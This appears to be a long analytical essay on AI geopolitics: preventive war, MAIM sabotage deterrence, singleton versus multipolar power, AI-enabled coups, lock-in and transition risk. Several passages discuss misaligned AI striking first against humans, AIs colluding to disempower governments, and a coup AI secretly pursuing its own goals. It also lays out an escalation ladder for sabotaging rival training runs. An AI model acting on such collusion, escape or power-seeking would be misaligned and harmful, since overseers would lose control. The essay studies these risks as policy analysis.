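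In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three ways a preventive war over advanced AI might start and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. That fits the bargaining model, in which the holder of a monopoly is the declining side because its advantage disappears when another state catches up. The monopolist would also be more likely to succeed, and would lose less by attacking, than a state that was behind in the race.

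Rendall and colleagues themselves have doubts about whether a state would attack a rival over AI. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power for running data centres. But they think the danger would grow if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

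### Striking first

An advantage to whoever attacks first can make peace unstable even if neither side is gaining power relative to the other. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce a promise not to shoot, neither can rely on the other to keep one.

Suppose A wins with a probability of 75 per cent if it attacks and 45 per cent if it has to defend, and each side loses a tenth of the value of what is in dispute by fighting. A will keep the peace only if it gets more than 0.65 of that value, and B only if A gets less than 0.55, so no deal satisfies both. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons before that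 July. He thinks the advantage mostly narrows the range of possible deals, which makes other problems harder to solve.

Nuclear weapons now discourage a first strike because the victim can still retaliate. Some analysts fear that AI could find the submarines and mobile launchers that make retaliation possible, or shoot down every missile. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that neither is likely. A state could cut its command systems off from outside networks, build decoys or choose its moves at random. If missile defences became too good, it could smuggle bombs into the enemy's cities in advance. An attacker would also have to get an immensely complicated operation right the first time, without being able to rehearse it against the real target.

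This is a good reason to think that being first to AGI wouldn't let a country safely invade a nuclear power, but it is weaker if the AI is far beyond human ability. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, and Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. His countermeasures also take time, and a government might not learn that it needed them until a crisis had begun.

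Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, notes that a government may attack because it thinks its rival will soon be able to disarm it with a first strike, even if no such strike is possible. The same fear could lead a weaker nuclear state to let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Automation helps to deter an attack by making retaliation more certain. But it also leaves people less time to notice a false alarm, and an enemy might trick the AI into raising one.

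### Prizes that no one can share

Fearon's remaining explanation is that the sides can't divide the prize, such as a throne. He finds this the least convincing of the three, because states can usually compensate the side that gives up the prize with money or concessions on other matters. Powell goes further and argues that it is really another problem of trust. If one side had a 60 per cent chance of winning the throne in a war, both would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds instead of fighting, but the loser might go to war anyway.

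Control of the first superintelligence could seem indivisible, since two governments can't both have the final say over what it does. But they could share its profits, each hold a veto over certain uses, or build two systems at the same time. All of these arrangements require each side to believe that the other won't seize full control later. If AI made promises enforceable, this cause of war would largely disappear.

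### Promises and threats between AIs

If AIs could let others inspect their motives and could bind themselves permanently, as Bostrom suggests, they would solve the problem of the rising power, because A could commit today to leaving B a fair share next year. But B would need proof that A was actually running the code it had shown B, and that A had no second system to use instead.

Extortion would be easier for a power whose AI could visibly bind itself to carry out a threat. Suppose one power threatens to destroy data centres worth $50 billion unless their owner pays $30 billion. The owner might ignore an ordinary threat, because carrying it out after a refusal would cost the attacker $5 billion and gain it nothing. If the attacker's AI had visibly bound itself to go ahead, the owner would lose less by paying. But if the owner's AI had already bound itself never to pay, the attack would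 go ahead and the two powers would lose $55 billion between them.

Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other does, perhaps before it knows enough to choose sensibly. If two rivals each bound themselves to accept no less than 60 per cent of a prize, they would certainly fight over it. Rules that let either side reconsider when both have made such demands would help, as long as they didn't encourage extortion.

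*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination among agents with the same goals, conflict among agents with different goals, and collusion against the interests of others. The causes it identifies include hidden information and a lack of trustworthy commitments, so the main explanations of wars between states also apply to AI agents. Better bargaining would prevent some of these conflicts but make collusion against humans easier.

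People and AIs could also fall into the pattern of A and B. A misaligned AI that was still weak but expected to grow would struggle to convince people that it would treat them well later, so they would have reason to shut it down at once. Rendall and colleagues point out that the AI could foresee this, and that both sides might then want to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. Proving its intentions would help such an AI only if they were good.

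### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues use these arguments to oppose an American race to superintelligence. Such a race could end in war or defeat by China, both familiar dangers of an arms race. It also carries a new danger, that neither country would control what it built. International-relations scholars usually ask which state will come out on top, but a superintelligence that escaped control could come out on top instead.

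A race gives countries the same reason to cut safety as it gives companies. It also encourages secrecy and makes rivals less willing to work together on safety research. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a comparison with the first atomic test, when the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of ten per cent or more to avoid falling behind.

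But a country that develops AI faster to lower its own chance of losing raises the other two risks. The best-known defence of racing comes from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of that lead to make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that China might attack before the United States got that far, that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home, and that the US government had shown little interest in using a lead for safety.

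Their case is strongest if China isn't already racing. They see no public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Public behaviour is limited evidence, because a government would want to hide such a programme. But if they are right, American talk of a race could start one. They would prefer the United States to share what it learns about safety, since no country gains when its rival loses control of an AI. The United States did something similar when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

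### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states prevent the shift in power by threatening any state that attempts it. They call the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain AI dominance, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. The rivals have a motive to do this because a superintelligence would threaten them whether it obeyed the other state or nobody.

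The sabotage would start quietly and become more severe if it failed:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn what the project is doing.
2. Agents or hackers secretly spoil the training, for instance by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks hit the cooling or power supply of data centres.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centres or their power plants.
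5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this situation already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders could still damage it. To keep the threat from causing a wider war, they want governments to explain in advance what would trigger each step, build data centres far from cities and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

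If the threat of sabotage deters states from attempting a sudden leap in AI, nobody has a reason to fight a preventive war. But sabotage also reduces the losses from attacking. In the bargaining model, a shift in power is worth fighting over only if it is at least as large as the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so a deniable attack with small losses could be worth making against even a modest advance. States might sabotage one another constantly, and each victim would have to decide whether a failed training run was bad luck or an attack.

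Nuclear deterrence also has a clearer trigger. A government knows when a bomb has destroyed one of its cities, but MAIM requires it to judge when a rival's research is about to become dangerous and to act before the rival has done any harm. If it waits too long, the rival may be too strong to stop, and if it acts too early, it will have attacked a nuclear power over a commercial product. Rendall and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a major project. If better algorithms eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, governments would have no large target to attack.

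Other critics oppose threats of preventive war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the great powers rely on restraint, mutual reassurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid a disaster however the AI race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it.

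These proposals conflict. Resilience deters attacks by making them look futile, but MAIM works only if attacks look effective, so Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings that nobody will build fortified data centres. A country that protected its projects against sabotage would be safer from a mistaken attack, but also freer to make a dangerous advance. Resilience therefore seems better for hospitals, power grids and ordinary AI services, whose survival threatens nobody. Protecting the most advanced projects would reassure outsiders only if they could see what was going on inside.

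### One, two or many great powers

Scholars have argued since the 1960s about how many great powers are safest. Kenneth Waltz favoured two, because each knows who its main rival is and can't leave it to other states to counter that rival. Karl Deutsch and David Singer favoured more, because states with many partners and rivals can give less attention to any one quarrel. They also expected arms races to be slower when a state's new weapons weren't all aimed at the same opponent.

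Simple arithmetic supports Waltz. Two powers form one pair that could go to war, and five powers form ten. If each pair had an independent 1 per cent chance of war every year, the yearly risk of at least one war would be 1 per cent with two powers and nearly 10 per cent with five. But the pairs aren't independent. If two of the five powers exhaust each other, the other three become relatively stronger, which gives the first two a reason for caution. Alliances, however, can also pull all five into one war.

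The historical record doesn't settle whether major powers fight less when strength is spread evenly among them or when it is concentrated. Singer and two colleagues compared wars among the major powers from 1820 to 1965 with how evenly those powers shared military and economic strength. An even spread went with less war in the nineteenth century, but concentration went with less war in the twentieth. Because the relationship reversed, it is a poor basis for a forecast about AI.

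A single dominant power rules out war between great powers but not other wars. William Wohlforth argued in the 1990s that American dominance would be peaceful because nobody could hope to challenge it. Nuno Monteiro later pointed out that the United States spent more than half of the first two decades after the Cold War fighting weaker states. People who share a government also fight one another. Powell cites figures showing that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Factions inside a country can fear a shift in power and distrust one another's promises just as states do.

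None of this evidence applies very well to advanced AI. The modern world has had one period with two superpowers and one with a single superpower. Both came after the invention of nuclear weapons, so nobody can separate the effect of the number of superpowers from the effect of nuclear weapons. The powers in these studies also needed years to build armies and industries, whereas an AI power could grow by copying software onto new chips.

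The finding most likely to apply to powers with advanced AI concerns changes in relative power rather than the number of powers. Rendall and colleagues draw on the work of Dale Copeland, who argued that major wars tend to begin when a strong state fears a deep decline. The bargaining model gives the same reason for war whether there are two powers or ten. Five powers whose AI improved at similar rates might therefore be safer than two powers, one of which was about to fall far behind the other.

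## The dangers and advantages of a single power

A single power that could overrule everyone else would end the danger of war between great powers, and it could stop companies and governments from racing to build dangerous AI. But if it went wrong, nobody would be strong enough to correct it.

### What only a single power may be able to do

The case for a singleton rests on problems that no participant can solve alone. Voluntary agreements solve some of these, but one important holdout may be enough to make an agreement fail. Bostrom argues that some of these problems may have no solution while many independent powers remain, whereas a singleton could make everyone comply.

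Arms races waste resources even when they don't lead to war, and a singleton would have nobody to arm against. It could also enforce promises between the powers beneath it, including a rising state's promise to treat a declining one fairly, which would remove a main reason for preventive war. Its engineers could take the time to make an AI system controllable without fearing that a careless rival would overtake them.

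A singleton could also stop selection against human values, by taxing or banning whatever lets ruthless systems outgrow the rest. Bostrom extends this argument to space, citing a model by Robin Hanson in which competing colonists burn up resources that everyone could have used, unless a singleton restrains them.

The case for a single power is probably strongest for technologies that let one actor do great damage. Suppose fifty governments must each keep their own people from making a pandemic pathogen, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of success over some period. The chance that all fifty succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. A world government could replace any that were careless or unwilling. But it would still have to police the same territory, so it would do no better where governments failed because the work is difficult.

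Bostrom also thinks a singleton could prevent extreme inequality, provided people set it up before any state or company gained a decisive advantage. A singleton formed afterwards would probably belong to whoever had the advantage.

These benefits count in favour of a singleton only if it does less harm than the problems it solves, and that depends on what kind of singleton it is.

### Government by vote or by rules

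Many objections to a single power are objections to dictators, and a singleton need not have one. In Bostrom's democratic world republic, the inhabitants or their elected representatives decide what the singleton does, and people pursue very different aims, as they do in a liberal democracy today. A moral code that its followers enforce on one another could also function as a singleton, without a central office. Bostrom also warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and meddlesome as a large human bureaucracy.

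A world authority might have a very short list of tasks, such as preventing private wars and banning a few weapons. But a body strong enough to stop the United States or China from breaking a weapons ban could probably overrule them on other matters too. Its constitution would limit it only if the people and machines that carry out its decisions refused improper orders. James Madison doubted that written limits alone, which he called "parchment barriers", could hold back people who wanted more power.

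A self-enforcing code avoids part of this problem, because there is no office for anyone to seize. But nobody would have clear authority to amend it. If the code contained a moral mistake, anyone who acted on a better view would be breaking the rules, and all the others would have reason to punish them.

### Errors with nobody outside to correct them

When one state among many goes wrong, others can limit the damage. Bostrom points out that they may intervene, that their inventions may reach its people, and that their success gives reformers a model to copy. Under a bad singleton, there would be no outside states to help in these ways.

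The same applies to honest mistakes. If one country approves a harmful drug, doctors can detect the harm by comparing its patients with those elsewhere. The harm would be larger and harder to notice if a world government approved the drug everywhere at once. A good singleton could keep some of this protection by letting regions try different policies, and Bostrom suggests that it might deliberately maintain a variety of societies. But the regions would keep their freedom only as long as the singleton considered it valuable.

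In *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a 2022 dissertation, Wu Jialin concludes that many competing AIs would be safer than one ruling AI in each of three cases. In the worst case, the AIs care nothing for people. A single AI could then exterminate humanity whenever it liked, but rival AIs might obstruct one another's attempts, if only to stop a competitor from gaining. In the best case, all the AIs want to help, and if one makes a well-meant mistake, the others can repair it. In the intermediate case, the AIs serve human interests only partly. People could join forces with the friendlier ones, whereas under a single AI they would have to accept whatever it gave them.

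This compares equivalent cases, but part of the conclusion comes from the definitions. Wu defines the competing AIs as unable to destroy or control one another, which excludes the wars that worry supporters of a singleton. The dissertation also doesn't estimate how likely each case is. Many AIs could be better than one in every case but worse overall if competition made the worst case much more likely.

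### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when a set of values or rulers becomes practically impossible to change. Past regimes changed partly because rulers died, successors disagreed and officials interpreted orders in their own way. A ruler with obedient AI could avoid these sources of change by writing goals into systems that copy themselves exactly and don't age. Bostrom thinks a singleton might last forever if surveillance, mind control and similar technologies let it block every internal challenge. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on research directions, warns that solving alignment wouldn't prevent lock-in, because AI that reliably obeys its operators could make states more stable and totalitarian than any before.

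A small change in a tyranny's yearly chance of falling can greatly change how long it is likely to last. If the chance is 2 per cent a year, the tyranny has a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. If AI cuts the yearly chance to 0.02 per cent, the tyranny has a 98 per cent chance of lasting a century and an 82 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

Lock-in can also do harm under well-meaning rulers, if they settle questions that later generations would have answered better. *Convergence and Compromise*, a paper from the AI research group Forethought, treats an early lock-in event as a major blocker, something that could keep people from reaching a mostly great future even if most of them wanted to.

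Lock-in could also happen under several powers. Five secure dictatorships might last as long as one, and a treaty dividing up space might be impossible to renegotiate. A single power could keep questions open, for example by forbidding anyone to claim distant galaxies until people had thought about how to use them. Rival powers would find it harder to wait, because each might fear that another would claim them first. Whether a single power prevents or causes lock-in therefore depends on whether its rulers doubt their own judgement, and the people who seize supreme power are unlikely to be those who doubt themselves most.

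### The contest for the only seat

Losing is worse if only one power can win, so contenders will take greater risks to avoid it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams take less care over safety the more they mind a rival's success, and they would presumably mind it most if the winner ruled everyone else permanently.

Such a contest also affects what kind of person wins. Suppose half the contenders are ruthless, and ruthlessness doubles a contender's chance of winning. The winner will then be ruthless two times in three. If five powers each got their ruler from a separate contest of this kind, all five rulers would be ruthless about 13 per cent of the time, but at least one would be ruthless 99.6 per cent of the time. Five powers are therefore safer than one if a single decent power can protect people, but more dangerous if a single ruthless power can ruin everyone.

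People could avoid a violent contest by creating the singleton through agreement. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts at a limited world government, both followed a world war. He suggests that another catastrophe might win support for something stronger. He says creating a singleton by force would be much more dangerous while its opponents still had significant power, but trying to prevent one could sometimes do harm too. Even a world republic that began peacefully would have a highest office, and ambitious people would compete for it.

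### Seizing power with AI workers and soldiers

Seizing a country has always required the help of many people. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could remove that need. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. A company or official could hide a loyalty to themselves in systems that the army later uses. A small group might also keep the AI that is best at hacking and planning to itself, so that nobody else could match its strategy.

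AI could also end institutions' need for people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, a dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball fears that ordinary people would then lose their part in the bargain on which political power has always rested. Ball leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but wrote the essay in his own name.

A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. If 1,000 people must keep a coup secret, and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is less than 1 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only ten people know, the chance is 95 per cent.

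A group may be able to take power without a coup. In an interview introduced by Qureshi, Rose Hadshar doubts that existing checks and balances will carry over to AI, because they developed over centuries for people working at human speed. A court that takes months to reach a decision could do little about a government reorganisation that an AI workforce finished in a weekend. Elections might continue while the group with the best AI made the important decisions.

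Stefan Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. He assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who allies with a leading AI company. Routes in which only a company's leader takes over add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger coming and has the means to stop it. The figures combine Torges's intuitions with a simple model whose inputs are also intuitions, and he gives wide ranges around them.

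Cotra (2026, *Could a company overpower nations?*) thinks that one of today's closely matched AI developers could gain unprecedented power in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Its government might be slow to notice, or might already depend on the company's systems for defence.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that a human coup could also help misaligned AI to take over. The plotters would have to trust their AI with the means to seize the country, and they couldn't easily use other people to control it. They might discover only after the coup that the AI had been pursuing its own goals.

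Having several powers protects only partly against all this. If plotters seize one country, the others can still resist, unless that country has a decisive lead. But rivalry also gives every government a reason to automate its army quickly. Cotra expects each military to come to depend on AI because the others do, and fears that misaligned systems in opposing armies might cooperate to disempower both governments. Torges's estimate also starts from today's world of many powers, so it partly reflects how easily such a world could end.

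### What history can and can't tell us

Nobody has ever ruled the whole world. Even now, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1 per cent. The evidence about unchecked power therefore comes from rulers who dominated one country or region and still had neighbours.

Neighbouring states have sometimes removed a murderous government. The Khmer Rouge killed well over a million Cambodians in less than four years, and lost power because Vietnam invaded. Other states can also support a good idea that one state has rejected. When the Ming court ended China's ocean voyages in the 1430s, there was no rival Chinese court to continue them, but when the king of Portugal turned Columbus down, he found a sponsor in Spain.

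Soldiers' reluctance to use force has mattered too, though less reliably. The leaders of the Moscow coup of August 1991 had tanks in the streets, but key units would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Soldiers in Beijing, however, had fired on the crowds two years earlier.

Advanced AI would weaken these protections. A singleton would have no neighbouring states, and AI soldiers would not be reluctant to follow orders unless somebody designed them to be. How long past tyrannies lasted is therefore a poor guide to how long one with advanced AI would last, and probably an underestimate.

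Other parts of the historical record may overstate the dangers of a single power with advanced AI. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated the harvests and the state took grain that people needed to survive. A ruler with honest AI inspectors would know that people were starving. Better information would not help people whom the ruler meant to harm. Great wealth might make neglect less deadly, since a tiny fraction of a vastly larger economy could keep everyone comfortable, but their welfare would then depend on the ruler's continued goodwill.

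The historical evidence on whether a singleton will form is also mixed. Bostrom thinks one probably will eventually, because people have organised on larger and larger scales, from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international institutions. Yet over the past century empires have broken up, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193. Bostrom acknowledges that some technologies, such as cryptography, could make strong central control harder.

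### How many people should hold power

The values of the people in charge may matter as much as the number of poles. Forethought's 2026 essay *The value of moral diversity* examines how many powerholders would give the best chance of a near-best future. A powerholder here is someone who helps determine what happens to the world's resources after superintelligence.

The central model has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas", a term from Buddhism, want to use as many resources as possible for what is truly best, which the essay describes as societies of diverse, flourishing beings. Rivals want as many resources for incompatible goals, such as making copies of themselves or leaving space untouched forever. Easygoers are content with a good life in or near our galaxy and care little about the rest of the universe.

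If people auction off space, easygoers will bid for the nearby galaxies, and distant resources will stay cheap. The bodhisattvas and rivals divide those between them. With *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, all equally rich on average, the fraction of the possible value that people achieve is

*B* / (*R* + *B*).

This means that one bodhisattva among thousands of easygoers could secure nearly everything of value.

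Now suppose that there are *N* powerholders, and that each is independently a bodhisattva with probability *p* or a rival with probability *q*. If at least one of them is a bodhisattva or a rival, the expected fraction is *p*/(*p* + *q*), because that is the chance that any particular bidder for the distant galaxies is a bodhisattva. If there is nobody of either type, the model counts the value as zero. The probability of that is (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ, so the expected value is

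*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ].

Suppose bodhisattvas and rivals each make up 1 in 10,000 people. With 1,000 powerholders, the chance of having at least one of either type is 18 per cent, and the expected value is half of that, or 9.1 per cent of the maximum. The expected value rises to 43.2 per cent with 10,000 powerholders and almost 50 per cent with 100,000. Adding more powerholders can't raise it further, because this adds rivals as fast as bodhisattvas. The 25 people in Torges's estimate would achieve about 0.25 per cent, and only if their values were as varied as those of 25 strangers.

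Forethought then adds destroyers, powerholders who would wipe out everything of value if they could. One might try to set off a physical chain reaction that destroyed the universe, or threaten to do so to extort concessions. If a single destroyer reduces the total to zero, and each powerholder is a destroyer with probability *d*, the expected value becomes

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [(1 − *d*)ᴺ − (1 − *d* − *p* − *q*)ᴺ].

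The first term in the brackets is the chance that there are no destroyers. The second removes the cases in which there are no bodhisattvas or rivals either. With the same rates for those two types, the results are:

| Powerholders | No destroyers | 1 destroyer in 1,000,000 | 1 destroyer in 100,000 | 1 destroyer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 43.2% | 42.8% | 39.1% | 15.9% |
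| 100,000 | 50.0% | 45.2% | 18.4% | 0.002% |

Adding a powerholder to a small group mainly raises the chance that it includes a bodhisattva, but a large group probably has one already, so adding more people mainly raises the risk of a destroyer. The best number of powerholders is about 27,000 if one person in a million is a destroyer, 15,000 if it is one in 100,000, and 5,500 if it is one in 10,000. A hundredfold increase in the destroyer rate cuts the best number only about fivefold.

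The result is much more sensitive to how rare bodhisattvas and rivals are. If both were a hundred times rarer, it would take a hundred times as many powerholders to get the same value in the model without destroyers. Forethought estimates that between 1 in 4 and 1 in a million people are bodhisattvas, by multiplying three guesses, for strong commitment to doing good, sound reflection and suitable starting intuitions. It expects rivals to be roughly as common, and guesses that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers. On average over these ranges, adding powerholders helps until there are about a million in the model without destroyers, or about 10,000 in the model with them.

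### Deals, arguments and the final estimate

The auction works only if rivals are rare. If a tenth of all people were rivals and 1 in 10,000 were bodhisattvas, the bodhisattvas would get about 0.1 per cent of the distant resources, however many powerholders there were. Forethought has a second model for cases where rivals are common but people still share some weaker values. If everyone valued a unit of spending on a shared moral good a thousandth as much as a unit spent on their own favourite project, nobody would fund the shared good on their own. But if 1,000 people each gave a unit, each would get back as much value as they gave up, and with more than 1,000 contributors, each would gain.

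If people value the shared good at a fraction *m* of their own project, a deal needs at least 1/*m* participants. Forethought guesses that *m* lies between a millionth and 1, so adding powerholders would make such deals more likely until there were about a million of them. The deals also require a way for a huge number of people to bargain or tax themselves. A world government could provide that, and so could rival powers if they could enforce agreements with one another.

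Powerholders may also improve one another's values by arguing. A lone dictator might hear only from flatterers and obedient AIs, while equals are freer to disagree. Forethought thinks most of this benefit comes from having ten to a hundred powerholders instead of one. The benefit might keep growing up to about 10,000, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who uses AI to search every known value system for insights the others have missed.

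The essay therefore estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and 1,000,000, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. A small group that seized power would probably be much more alike. If 25 plotters had identical values, the chance that they were bodhisattvas would be the same as for one person, 1 in 10,000 at the rates used above.

The essay also assumes that twice the resources produce twice the value. If extra resources add less and less value, the case for diversity is probably stronger. The essay also leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of those likely to seize it, so Forethought's best guess, given all this, is that the true optimum is above the range. The practical conclusion is that preventing coups by tiny groups matters more than preventing milder concentration, such as growing inequality of wealth.

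The choice between one power and many depends most on whether one person could destroy everything. Forethought thinks this rather unlikely, because the others would see the danger and could demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system. If one person could, giving that ability to all 8.3 billion people would be hopeless, since even if only 1 in 100 million used it, that would be about 83 people.

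But the number of powerholders can differ from the number of poles. Five rival dictatorships might have only five powerholders, while a democratic world republic, though a single pole, could have billions. A republic could give its citizens a share of the world's resources without giving any of them the means to destroy it. It would have to divide those resources or let people trade them, because a simple majority vote on their use would leave a few bodhisattvas with nothing. A million people who each controlled an independent superintelligence would have as much moral variety, but any destroyer among them would be much harder to stop.

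## Whether the transition needs more central direction than the destination

The safest arrangement to live under may not be the safest one for building superintelligence. Someone could want many independent powers in the long run but a single authority to manage the arrival of superintelligence. Someone else could want a world government eventually but distrust anyone who tried to create one in a hurry. To compare such plans, people have to weigh the danger of reaching a new arrangement against the danger of staying in it.

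### One-off and continuing risks

A step risk is a risk people face once, when they move from one condition to another, such as from a world without superintelligence to a world with it. A state risk lasts as long as a condition does, so the total risk grows over time. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. If nobody can deflect them, the chance of an impact by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029. Delay always adds to a state risk, but its effect on a step risk depends on how people use the extra time.

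Suppose people can either take one gamble with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, after which they are safe, or live among rival powers whose conflicts bring a 0.2 per cent chance of disaster every year. The chance that the rivals avoid disaster for *t* years is 0.998ᵗ, which falls to 90 per cent, the same as for the gamble, after ln(0.9)/ln(0.998) ≈ 53 years. The table also shows the total risk if the yearly risk starts at 0.2 per cent and then shrinks by 1 or 2 per cent of its value each year.

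| Years | One gamble | Constant yearly risk | Yearly risk shrinks by 1% a year | Yearly risk shrinks by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 53 | 10% | 10% | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 10% | 18% | 12% | 8.3% |
| 500 | 10% | 63% | 18% | 9.5% |
| No limit | 10% | 100% | 18% | 9.5% |

Over the next few decades, living among the rivals is safer. Over centuries, the gamble is safer if the yearly risk stays the same, because even a small constant risk eventually leads to disaster. But if the yearly risk shrinks by 2 per cent a year, the total risk never reaches 10 per cent. Someone who cares about the distant future should therefore ask whether treaties, defences and institutions will keep making rivalry safer, even if slowly.

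The example favours the gamble by assuming perfect safety afterwards. A single power could become a tyranny in any year, and a yearly risk of 0.05 per cent would move the break-even point from 53 years to 70. The example also favours the rivals by ignoring the risk they would run in building superintelligence themselves. If that risk were 5 per cent, and the single power were perfectly safe afterwards, the break-even point would come after 27 years.

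People also disagree about the size of today's state risks. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary, Bostrom thought the danger of remaining without advanced AI was low compared with the danger of creating it, which is a reason not to hurry. Kenzi Amodei objected that nobody has seen a sign of another civilisation among some 10²² visible stars. Something may stop civilisations before they spread through space, and it probably isn't runaway AI, because such an AI would spread too. If the obstacle is still ahead of us, waiting is more dangerous than Bostrom thought. But it may be behind us, for instance if life hardly ever begins.

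Speed affects the two kinds of risk differently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, first consider a danger that depends only on how advanced technology is, as when people can make a new virus but not yet a vaccine. Getting through that period faster lowers the total risk. At 0.5 per cent a year, the total is 9.5 per cent if the period lasts 20 years and 4.9 per cent if it lasts ten.

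Trammell and Aschenbrenner then consider the risk that comes from developing technology. If doubling the speed of development doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays about the same, because it lasts half as long. If doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk, the total roughly doubles. That could happen if risky experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another, which is plausible when several laboratories are racing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the overall effect of speed on this kind of risk is ambiguous, partly because people who expect a richer future may spend more on protecting it.

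### Why rivals might act too soon

Even if everyone agrees about the risks, separate powers may launch a superintelligence earlier than is best for humanity. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) assumes that people face a constant background risk of λ per year until they launch, and that safety work reduces the risk of launching at a rate of *r* per year. The best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to

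λ / (λ + *r*).

If humanity's background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1 per cent. After that, another year of waiting adds more background risk than the launch risk it removes.

But a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it thinks it has a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, it will launch when the risk is still about 9 per cent. If the launch risk starts at 20 per cent, this government would wait about eight years, while humanity would do best to wait nearly thirty. Binder adds that publishing a new safety technique could do harm if it made launching acceptable to such a government before it was acceptable for everyone else.

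An authority that represented everybody would have no such reason to hurry, which is one of the better arguments for central direction during the transition. But it might delay too long. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that a single dominant actor or an international body could keep postponing the launch, whereas competition would probably prevent endless delay.

### Three plans for the transition

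Some people want to concentrate control of AI first and distribute power later. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* holds that most of the benefit would come from a project with two features. It would have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and it would make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Where possible, it would avoid settling major questions permanently. The plan needs five premises:

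1. The step to superintelligence is more dangerous than a short period of concentrated power.
2. A single project would take that step more safely than several rivals would.
3. The project can get its monopoly without provoking a war.
4. Its members can keep any one government or person from taking it over.
5. Once the danger has passed, it will give up its power.

Others want to keep several powers throughout the transition. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) raises concerns about measures that hand more control to a supposedly good AI, reduce competition between AI companies, or limit advanced AI to a chosen few. In its view, a future in which AI or a small group of unelected people controlled humanity wouldn't be good, even if everyone were well off. This position allows for safety rules, but it requires that several developers can get through the transition without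 a disaster and that the yearly risk from their rivalry doesn't stay high for centuries.

A third group wants to slow the transition so that institutions can keep up. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks readers to imagine all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 arriving within ten years. In reality, governments took 23 years after the first atomic bombs to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At ten times the speed, they would have had little more than two years. Courts and parliaments would struggle at that pace whether there was one power or several.

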